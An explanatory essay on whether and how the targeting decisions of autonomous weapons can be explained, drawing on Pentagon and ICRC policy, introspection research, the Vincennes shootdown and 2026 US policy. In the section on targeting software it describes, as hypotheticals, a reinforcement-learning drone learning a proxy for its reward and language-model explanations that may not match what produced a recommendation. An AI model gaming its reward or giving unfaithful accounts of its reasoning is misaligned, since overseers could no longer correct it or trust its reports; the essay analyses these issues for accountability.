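# Explaining why an AI weapon acted: what testing, records and interpretability can show

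## Weapons that select targets, and what it means to ask why

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select targets and apply force to them without further action by an operator. The US Navy has used one such weapon since 1980, the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships at short range against missiles and aircraft. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a person normally controls the gun, but when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the gun fires on them by itself. Newer designs add machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to examples rather than write a rule for recognising targets.

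People who use force have to answer for it. A commander, a court or the family of someone killed can ask a soldier why he fired and compare his reply with the other evidence. With an autonomous weapon, it is less clear whom to ask. The person who activated it chose roughly where and when it would operate, but not the particular target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, considers this the central issue. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, because sensor readings and a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, trigger the strike. Part of the explanation for why the weapon hit a particular vehicle therefore lies in the machine. The machine may be a black box, meaning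 that people can see its inputs and outputs without understanding how it gets from one to the other.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and advisory systems

There are many competing definitions of these weapons. The US Department of Defense's and the ICRC's are similar, and Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, finds that acceptance of them is growing. The Department's definition is in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can select targets itself, which means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The weapon is still autonomous if an operator watches and can call off the attack, but the directive then calls it an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon system. A weapon system is semi-autonomous if its users intend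 it to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still do a great deal on its own, such as tracking, timing the shot and steering itself to impact.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A missile is semi-autonomous if an officer sends it against a column that a scout plane has just photographed. The same missile, unmodified, is autonomous if it is sent to find any tank of that model in a valley. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case that the wording leaves open. A swarm of drones is sent to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover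 by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether the operator selected those tanks.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that these definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is. Even a landmine is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, though the Pentagon's directive excludes mines. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The drone is therefore semi-autonomous because of how its users operate it.

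A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for a person who then decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish it from an autonomous weapon by how a mistake leads to harm. A false identification inside an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack, whereas one in a decision-support system does harm only if someone acts on it. They add that the distinction can blur in practice, and some analysts want to redraw it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which assigns targets to a fleet of drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon once it can do so without an operator, because the software is then selecting the targets. The Pentagon's definitions may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5,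 2026 gave it 90 days to update the 2023 directive.

### What does the selecting

How easy it is to find out why a weapon acted depends less on these categories than on the kind of software that picks the target. There are four kinds of such software.

Written rules are the oldest way for a weapon to select targets. Wood notes that guns for close-in missile defence identify threats mainly by an aircraft's speed and heading. With invented numbers, such a rule might be to fire on any object that approaches faster than 200 metres a second on a path that will pass within 300 metres of the ship. An engineer can read this rule in the program, look up the speed and heading that the radar measured, and state exactly why the gun fired. This explanation is complete, but it may be less informative than it looks, because the rule does not distinguish a missile from a friendly jet that flies home fast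 and straight. Wood also allows that a rule-based program can contain so many interlocking functions that no one could feasibly work through them.

A trained image recogniser, by contrast, is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in an image and produces a score for each category, such as 0.94 for "tank". During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the scores match the labels people have given to a large set of pictures. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile with such a recogniser in its seeker, which no one can overrule after launch. An investigator with access to the software can inspect every weight and repeat every multiplication, but will not find a line that mentions turrets or gun barrels. The software often applies a short, readable rule to the network's score, such as "engage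 if the score exceeds 0.9". Citing that rule gives a true reason for a shot, but it doesn't explain what in the picture produced the score.

Engineers can also let software learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The result is a policy, a function that takes in the current situation and returns an action, such as turn, wait or attack. In a simulator, the policy acts many thousands of times and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The training algorithm changes the policy to raise the expected total reward, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. People write the reward function and can read it, but the policy is normally another neural network, as hard to read as the image recogniser. The policy may not have learned what its designers meant to reward, though people often assume it has. A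 drone rewarded for destroying simulated rocket launchers may have learned to recognise launchers, or it may have learned to fly to the sort of clearing where the simulator's designers tended to put them, and it would have received the same reward either way. A single action can also be hard to interpret alone, because a turn that looks pointless may lead to a higher reward a minute later.

A language model generates text piece by piece, each time computing the probability of every possible next piece from the text so far. Its most likely military use is in decision support. Just Security describes a proposal by the company Scale AI for "agentic warfare", in which AI agents digest incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. The use of language models in weapons is also disputed. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over whether Anthropic's model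 Claude could be used in fully autonomous weapons. A language model's weights are as opaque as those of the other three kinds of system, though it can seem the most readable because only it can respond to the question "why?" in sentences. Those sentences are further output from the same network, and they may or may not match what produced the recommendation. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what produced the action.

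Real weapons can combine these parts. A drone might use a recogniser to find vehicles, a written rule to discard any outside the permitted area, and a learned policy to choose its approach. An investigator could then fully explain why the drone ignored a lorry outside that area, but could explain very little about why it attacked another.

How much this matters today is debatable. Wood points out that most autonomous weapons now in service use little or no AI and follow clear targeting parameters. He argues that a soldier using one needs to predict when it will work and when it will not, but does not need to explain each action. That seems right for the person deploying the weapon, but it is less convincing for someone investigating a strike on the wrong vehicle. Wood himself thinks explanations are valuable to designers and to people who troubleshoot unexpected behaviour.

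### Testing and legal review

Engineers, test officers and lawyers examine this software before it reaches a battlefield. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. For the ship's gun, this would mean confirming that the software computes speed and heading correctly. Validation checks that a system built to that specification suits its intended use, so testers would need to find out whether "fast and approaching" picks out real threats in the waters where the ship will sail. Test and evaluation is the broader work of running trials and judging the results. Developmental tests happen while engineers are still building the system. In operational tests, the kind of people who will use the finished system try it under conditions as close to real ones as the testers can manage.

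The Department of Defense requires all of these for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and wants the trials to include adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. A test result applies to only one version of a system, so software changes made after the first operational trials have to go through appropriate tests again to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and three again before fielding. A later version needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ enough from what those officials approved.

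A weapon's operating envelope is the range of places, times, targets and environments for which people have tested and approved it. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask for more input. Envelopes have so far been narrow. The ICRC finds that militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with a human supervisor who can step in. The long record of a gun like the Phalanx comes from similar conditions, so it is weak evidence about how a drone would perform when looking for vehicles near a town.

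The directive's glossary shows what this testing is for. A "failure" is a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as intended. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The stated goal is to reduce such engagements to acceptable levels, not to eliminate the risk by never firing. Both definitions concern what the weapon does, so a hit on the right tank meets neither, even if the recogniser was responding to the tracks in the mud behind it. A separate clause of the directive calls for technology that relevant personnel can explain, but a system can pass a performance test without being explainable, because the test scores only whether it did the right thing.

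Lawyers carry out the weapon review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The vast majority of states are parties to the treaty, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*. The United States has signed but not ratified it, but the Pentagon's directive requires its own legal reviews, including a preliminary one before senior officials approve formal development and a completed one before they approve fielding.

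Article 36 lets each state decide how to review a weapon, as the ICRC notes in its guide for reviewers. The ICRC recommends that the review start as early as possible, always before the weapon is used, and that its outcome bind those who develop or buy the weapon, whether the reviewers approve it, stop it, demand changes or restrict how soldiers may use it. Such restrictions can make a legal finding part of the weapon's operating envelope. Because the review takes place before any strike, reviewers have only specifications, test results and whatever the developers can say about how the system works.

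### Three questions inside "why did it fire?"

Someone who asks why a weapon carried out a strike may be asking which inputs, rules or internal states made it act, what rule or goal the action served, or whether that was a good reason to use force. An explanation gives the causes of the action, while a justification gives an account of why those causes were good reasons for it under law, orders and ethics. Someone can fully explain an act that nobody could justify, as with the ship's gun and the friendly jet.

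An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A commander sends an armed drone over a valley between five and seven in the morning to destroy mobile rocket launchers. The drone carries a trained image recogniser and attacks anything that scores above 0.9 as a launcher. At 5:40 it dives on a vehicle and destroys it. The vehicle was a launcher, its crew was preparing to fire, and there were no civilians in the valley.

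The purpose of the attack was to carry out the order to destroy launchers, by way of the 0.9 rule. An engineer then takes the last image from the drone's camera and digitally removes the camouflage net over the vehicle. The score falls from 0.93 to 0.31. When she puts the net back and paints out the launch rails instead, the score hardly changes. In the training pictures, most of the launchers were under nets and most of the lorries were not, so the recogniser had learned to rely on the nets. The strike hit a lawful target and did what the commander wanted, but the net that largely caused it could not have justified it, since a lorry full of hay might also be under one.

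The answers change again if the recogniser responded to the launch rails, as its designers hoped, but a family fleeing along the road had stopped beside the launcher. The cause is now the right sort of feature, and the purpose is the same as before. Whether the attack was justified depends on the family, about whom the recogniser computed nothing.

The drone that responds to nets could do very well on a test range. If testers put launchers under nets among uncovered lorries, it might pick the right vehicle 98 times out of 100, and that score would be accurate. Putting a net over a lorry would quickly expose the fault, which is a reason to believe that varied enough tests can reveal a good deal about what a system relies on. But testers would have to think of that test, and of whatever else the recogniser might have learned. It is a further question whether passing rigorous tests shows what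 a system's reasons are.

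## What a human operator's account of a decision is worth

Many people think that investigators should be able to learn as much about a strike by an autonomous weapon as they can by questioning a soldier who fired. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, quotes Liz O'Sullivan, who quit her job over her company's work on such weapons. When someone asks why a weapon killed a person, O'Sullivan wrote, "the complete lack of an answer simply will not do". The argument behind this has four steps:

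1. After a strike, other people can question the operator who chose the target, and the operator can give reasons.
2. Those answers help commanders correct mistakes, help courts decide who is to blame, and help the people harmed to get an acknowledgement or compensation.
3. A weapon that selects targets by itself takes the operator's place, so nobody is left to give those answers.
4. The weapon must therefore come with something equivalent.

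The standard this conclusion sets for the weapon depends on how accurate operators' accounts are. If operators usually know why they acted, the weapon's account would have to be accurate too. But if they often make up a plausible story without realising it, a program that generates plausible stories would count as equivalent, even though it wouldn't help anyone find a fault. Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and an Army reserve lawyer, thinks people are much worse at explaining themselves than the argument assumes.

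### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it.

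In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to steer their answers in a later task. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was supposed to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned a pair when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

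When the experimenters asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the cues had probably affected them. To check these reports, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number the cue had influenced. They estimated the second number by subtracting the number of uncued students who gave the target word from the number of cued students who gave it. The ratio would have been 100% if the right number of students had reported an influence, but it ranged from 0 to 244% across the eight words.

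People also report influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a passage about the baby's messy crib did not detectably change the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the passage believed the passage had increased it. Students who had not read the passage predicted much the same effect. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's explanation that people rely on a general theory of what would cause such a reaction, rather than a memory of what did. If they are right, a soldier's account of why he fired may be little better informed than a colleague's guess.

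Nisbett and Wilson expect people to explain their own decisions correctly when the real cause was plausible and easy to notice. That condition matters for one of Kovite's examples, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who decided in 1983 that a warning of American nuclear missiles was false. He explained that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, that the warning system was new, that the message had passed its checks suspiciously fast and that ground radars had not confirmed it. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, which Kovite thinks probably drove the decision. But Petrov had noticed each of the things he listed, and each could plausibly have influenced his decision, so Nisbett and Wilson's work gives no particular reason to disbelieve him.

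Kovite's case from Afghanistan is more troubling. In 2011, American soldiers saw what they took for men digging a fighting position, at least one with a weapon on his back, and their commander called in an air attack. They were actually girls cutting grass with sickles. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers there every day of the previous week, and Kovite suggests that this primed them to see danger. The soldiers could easily have told an investigator about those attacks, but it is much less likely that they could have said whether the attacks had made them mistake sickles for rifles.

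Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their experiments. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own predictions of those influences were no better than their subjects' reports. Some subjects may have been right that another factor mattered more than the one being tested, and some may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. The effects are also averages over groups, so nobody can tell which students said "Tide" because of the cue.

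In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Three times per participant, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. After excluding two people who saw through the trick, the researchers had 354 swaps to analyse. Participants noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting everything that came out in later interviews.

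When the photographs were swapped, most participants explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found these as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the face in the swapped photograph had. A few instead cited a feature of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, although the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Their explanations retained a trace of the real reason. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

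Choosing between strangers' faces is very different from deciding to kill someone, and the researchers were certain that most people would have caught the swaps if they had been told to look for them. Even so, the lesson for an investigator is that a witness's confidence and detail are poor evidence that the reasons he gives are the real ones, so the investigator needs an independent record to compare them with.

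### What the crew of the Vincennes reported

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers that can track many aircraft at once, had stored the radar data on magnetic tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these data with the crew's testimony.

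Captain Will Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after his ship detected the aircraft. During that time he was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books fell off the desks. Early on, a crew member announced that the aircraft was an F-14, because his equipment had picked up a military identification code. The tapes contain only a civilian code from Flight 655. The crew member had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield, which military aircraft also used, and may have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground.

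In the last minute or so, the tactical information coordinator, who passed information about aircraft to the command team, repeatedly reported that this one was losing height and gaining speed. According to the tapes, it climbed steadily and was at about 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. The coordinator's screen would have shown the climb. Three other crew members supported him, but the investigators could not establish whether they had reached that view independently. Rogers's air defence adviser also told him, as a fact, that the aircraft had veered off its route into an attack profile. It was still inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, a little over three nautical miles from the centreline. The adviser said he "had no reason to doubt" the men who gave him the reports, and he didn't check the altitude on the console in front of him, though he could have.

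The crew's version became the official one for a time. The ship's report after the engagement described a descending aircraft, and officials at first told the public the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus*. Without the tapes, the matching accounts of several witnesses might have settled the matter.

The mismatch was so stark that the investigating admiral sent for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a man who is sure that a fighter is attacking may reject readings that don't fit. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, considered this the most reasonable explanation. It may well be true, but nobody could test it by putting the coordinator back at his console, under the same stress, without the false F-14 report. The experts were relying on their sense of what would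 plausibly make a man misread a screen. Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own behavior in the same way.

Crist and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also disagreed about whether the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal". In support of this, Rogers had declined to fire at 20 miles, when his adviser wanted to, because no electronic signals confirmed that the aircraft was a fighter. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had settled the issue, since the aircraft was still closing and had not answered any warnings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he also pointed out that Rogers already had permission to fire when the report came, 20 to 30 seconds before he fired. Rogers testified that the altitude was one piece of information among many. He may have been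 right, but people are often wrong about how much a piece of information affected their decision. The investigators had excellent radar data and the captain's sworn testimony, and they still could not say whether he would have fired if he had known that the aircraft was climbing.

Questioning the crew was still useful. From the tapes alone, the shooting would have looked baffling, because the radar had tracked a climbing airliner correctly and the ship had fired on it anyway. Testimony revealed what the men believed and whom they had trusted. The investigators also could not extract any data from the display system that the captain and his senior officers used, so the tapes held what the radar measured but not everything the officers had looked at.

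The answers did help identify what to correct. Crowe recommended that the large screens in front of the captain show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and that a senior officer confirm important reports, particularly just before the captain fires. Neither change depends on knowing exactly what the coordinator was thinking.

The operators' accounts of the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 were less useful for assigning blame and securing redress. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigation blamed the operators and not Aegis, but hardly anyone faced consequences. Crist sent the adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told the captain. Crowe thought the mistakes did not amount to culpable conduct, and the secretary of defense had the letter withdrawn. According to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*, President Reagan sent Iran a note of deep regret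 without a formal apology, and the two governments did not reach a settlement until 1996. Having people to question therefore does not guarantee that anyone will be held to account, and those who argue for equivalence should not assume that it does.

### Whom the machine replaces

An autonomous weapon still leaves people to question, although the argument also assumes that it doesn't. The decision on the Vincennes involved an operator who identified the aircraft, a coordinator who reported its movements, an adviser who interpreted the reports and a captain who gave the order. An autonomous weapon might do the work of all four, but a commander would still have chosen where and when to use it, engineers would have chosen its training data, and officials would have approved it. Investigators can question all of these people, but none of them can say from memory why the weapon picked one vehicle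 and not the one beside it.

The gap also differs from system to system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another. If a gun follows a written rule about speed and heading, an engineer can more reliably say why it fired than most operators could. With a decision-support system, the person who approved the target can still be asked why, but her answer may be only that the software ranked it first, much as the adviser on the Vincennes had simply believed his colleagues. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such answers more likely.

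Software has at least one advantage over the coordinator, since engineers may be able to rerun it on the same data. That is a reason to expect more from an account of what a machine did than from a sailor's account of his own actions.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. The human brain is largely a black box too. When a judge or an official explains a decision, nobody expects a description of her neural activity, and a few sentences about the factor that mattered most are usually enough.

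Zerilli and colleagues do support a right to an explanation of decisions made by algorithms, but they disagree with other supporters about what form the explanation should take. They think software should explain itself as people do, in terms of something like beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this level of description the "intentional stance". An account of the software's internal workings could be too long and technical to help the person affected by the decision.

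This seems reasonable when someone wants to know why she was refused a loan, but it works less well when a weapon has hit the wrong target. On the intentional stance, the drone whose recogniser had learned to rely on camouflage nets attacked a lorry because it took the lorry for a rocket launcher and its goal was to destroy launchers. That is true, and a commander might accept it, but an engineer could not learn about the nets from it. Zerilli and colleagues accept that an explanation can be adequate for one audience and inadequate for another.

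Kovite suggests that software could become more transparent than soldiers. Part of her evidence is the 2015 American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. Before the attack, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The man on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people were hostile. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to use such circular reasoning.

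Her comparison is uneven because it sets soldiers as they are against software that researchers hoped to build. At Kunduz, the human reasoning was bad, but it was spoken aloud before the attack, so a listener could have challenged it. If a recogniser had sent the aircrew only a score, they would have had no reasoning to challenge.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* offers a different reply to the double-standard charge. It grants that people are just as opaque as software, but argues that opacity matters because of what it hides. The hidden processes in people evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, so we know roughly how they go wrong. AI systems vary widely, change quickly and may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Hill's examples are an AI that destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions, and software that invents new and better-hidden forms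 of discrimination.

The drone is a smaller example of this. Navies have long known that frightened, tired people make mistakes, and they can build checks around that. But they would not expect a lookout to become less sure he was seeing a rocket launcher once its net was removed, as the recogniser did. Hill's argument has limits, though. The crew of the Vincennes failed in a familiar way, and everyone on the aircraft still died. The argument also gives no reason to be stricter with a simple written rule, which behaves more consistently than any sailor. It supports a higher standard for trained networks, mainly those whose mistakes nobody can yet predict.

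### Reasons as promises

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, thinks the double-standard charge overlooks that when people give a reason, they not only partly describe what happened but also commit themselves to acting consistently with it. Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant for lack of experience and soon afterwards hires someone with even less. Her colleagues will criticise her for inconsistency rather than conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Peters argues that because people know this, they tend to bring their later conduct into line with the reasons they have given.

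He cites follow-ups to the experiments with swapped photographs. When participants later saw the same pair of faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended rather than the one they had first chosen. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, people received false feedback about their own political opinions, and many went on to defend views they had not expressed. The change in their opinions lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the views.

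Opaque software doesn't adjust its later decisions to match an explanation, at least when a second program produces the explanation. Peters imagines a system that predicts whether a convict will reoffend. The explaining program attributes a prediction to age when the system relied on ethnicity. A person who gave age as her reason might start to decide by age, but the software will keep using ethnicity, and the explanation will stay false until a programmer notices.

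Peters adds that a hunch can have respectable origins. A doctor may have consciously learned a rule and the reasons for it, then applied it so often that she has forgotten the reasons. By analogy, an experienced radar operator's quick judgement may rest on good training even if he can't explain it. Peters acknowledges that people can absorb prejudices in the same way.

All this helps less in investigating a past strike than it might seem to. A commitment made after the event cannot change what caused it, as Peters recognises, and the people in the follow-up experiments committed themselves to choices they had never made. It does give investigators some ability to predict what an operator will do. An officer who tells an inquiry that he fired because an aircraft was descending has given his superiors a standard to hold him to, and he will probably check the altitude next time. But even this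 has limits, since the coordinator on the Vincennes misread a screen, and promising to read it correctly would not make him much more likely to do so in the next battle.

Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than software, and he knew of no study that had compared how well people's explanations and software's explanations predict later decisions. Part of his case is that people seldom accuse one another of inconsistency, which might only mean that they seldom notice it. He also compares a single person with a single system, which leaves out organisations such as an air force. If an air force's engineers discover that a recogniser relies on nets, they can retrain it, test it again and answer for the result. The engineers are then the ones making the commitment, which is worth something only if they have the power to change the software.

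His warning about trust is perhaps more important for weapons. People are used to hearing reasons from speakers who can be held to what they say, so they may trust a machine just as much when it produces similar sentences, which is an obvious danger with language models.

### What an equivalent would have to do

The British organisation Article 36 proposes making explanation a legal requirement in its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*. There, "explicability" means that people can understand a technology's inner workings well enough to hold someone to account for its use. Civilian law and policy already impose such requirements on systems themselves, and include explanation in what people are owed when automated data processing harms them. The organisation argues that a similar rule for autonomous weapons would prohibit some kinds of system outright, give weapon reviewers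 a basis for examining new designs, and help courts judge how people had used the weapons that remained legal.

A rule like this can be demanding or almost empty, depending on what counts as understanding. If a fluent, sensible-sounding reason were enough, the people who explained why they had picked the wrong photograph would pass. It is more useful to ask what the account is for. An equivalent to the operator's account would have four jobs:

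1. Find the fault. Investigators need to know whether the sensor, the recogniser, a written rule or a person's instructions went wrong, and what misled it. The account has to be true, because an engineer who believes a plausible but false one will repair the wrong part.
2. Prevent its repetition. Someone must have the authority to change the software or restrict its use, and must then check that the change worked. This is more urgent with software than with a sailor, since every copy of a recogniser has the same fault. It may not require a full explanation: a commander can ground the drones as soon as he learns that they attack covered lorries, before anyone knows why.
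3. Assign responsibility. Punishing a program achieves nothing, so a court needs to know what people knew and did. An engineer who saw the fault in a test and kept quiet is in a different position from a commander who sent the drone outside its operating envelope, or from one who followed every instruction. No account of the recogniser alone can separate these cases.
4. Answer those harmed. A family wants to know what happened, in words they can follow, from someone entitled to admit a mistake and offer compensation. They may not care which part of an image produced the score, but they will want to know whether anybody had reason to expect it. A government can apologise and pay before its engineers have found the fault.

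## Writing a requirement for explanation that can be tested

A government that wants people to be able to explain a weapon's actions has to write that requirement into a document that designers, testers and approving officials will follow. Testers can agree on whether a missile landed within three metres of its target by measuring the distance, but they can't check whether a weapon is "explainable" until someone has decided who must explain what, how soon, and what would count as getting it wrong.

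### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023), has a single clause on explanation. It requires designers to choose technology and data that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The clause covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, including those that don't need approval from senior officials.

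Read literally, the clause covers technologies and data sources, not individual strikes. The drone that hunts rocket launchers, for example, has learned to rely on camouflage nets. An engineer could arguably satisfy the clause by describing how image recognisers work and where the training pictures came from, without knowing why the drone dived on a particular vehicle at 5:40. "Relevant personnel" could mean the engineer, the operator or an investigator. The amount of explanation only has to be "appropriate", given what could happen if the weapon hit the wrong target or an intruder interfered with it. It makes sense to demand more explanation for a drone near a town than for a gun at sea, but the wording doesn't make clear how much more.

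The directive also includes five ethical principles for AI that the Department adopted in 2020, one of which is "traceable". Under it, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with data sources and design documents that others can audit. This mostly concerns how the weapon was built. Someone who audited the drone's training data might notice that most of the launchers were under nets, a valuable clue, but the documents wouldn't show whether the recogniser had come to depend on the nets.

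The directive is far more specific about testing. Besides holding trials against an enemy who adapts, testers must check that a weapon's AI is robust and its software can withstand cyberattacks, analyse emergent behaviour that nobody anticipated, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. None of this testing requires anyone to explain anything. Before fielding, senior officials check that trained operators can readily understand the controls and that the AI is consistent with the ethical principles. Those principles include traceability, but the directive gives no way to measure it.

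The reprogramming test comes closest, because it is meant to let people correct unintended behaviour soon after they discover it. But engineers could retrain the drone in an afternoon without knowing that nets were the problem.

The Department seems to have recognised part of the problem. It told its research and engineering chief and its chief digital and AI officer to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the ethical principles into practice. Leaving the details to them is reasonable, because the policy has to cover both ship's guns and drones. But "explainable" has little practical force until those officials, or the people who write the contract for a particular weapon, set testable requirements for it.

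### What changed in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump set a new standard for all AI that the national security agencies adopt. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), it must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines each term:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
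- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

The memorandum mentions neither explainability nor traceability. The drone that relies on nets could plausibly meet most of this standard. It finds launchers dependably on the test range, a supervisor can watch it and call it back, and engineers can retrain it to hunt something else. Robustness is most likely to cause trouble, because the drone's scores would drop if the enemy stopped using nets. Testers who saw that drop would know something was wrong, but not necessarily what. Steerability concerns internal behaviour, but it may not require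 insight into the network, because ordinary training already shapes a network's internals without anyone understanding them.

Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, takes the standard to mean in practice that a system is secure, that people test it before deployment and monitor it while it runs, and that they can cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. These measures help before and during a strike, but they help much less in working out afterwards why the strike happened. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which includes the analysis of technical malfunctions, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text.

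The memorandum puts responsibility on commanders and agency heads. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official likewise said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Assigning responsibility this way settles who must answer for a strike, but it doesn't help that person find out what went wrong. If anything, it gives commanders a stronger reason to want explanations, since they will be blamed for faults they can't see.

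The Pentagon's 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 ran out on 3 September, and the memorandum orders annual reviews from then on. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or kept the word "explainable". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes the Pentagon's plan to bring its drone efforts under one headquarters by October 2027 and mentions no new directive. This is weak evidence that none was issued, because an article about a new command could easily leave it out. The 2023 clause is the safest one to work from, though a newer version may have replaced it.

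Standard methods for testing AI were due by 3 October, 120 days after the memorandum. They could include a test of explanation, but agencies have to publish them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never know whether the methods include one.

Not every critic of the update prioritized explanation either. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, worried that a rushed update would compress testing. His six questions covered friendly fire, enemy manipulation, civilian harm and what allies had been told, but not whether anyone could explain a mistaken strike.

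### What Congress proposed

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, comes closer to a testable requirement. It would require records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" detailed enough for people to review compliance after an engagement. Senior officials would also have to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that it has secure logging to make its actions traceable.

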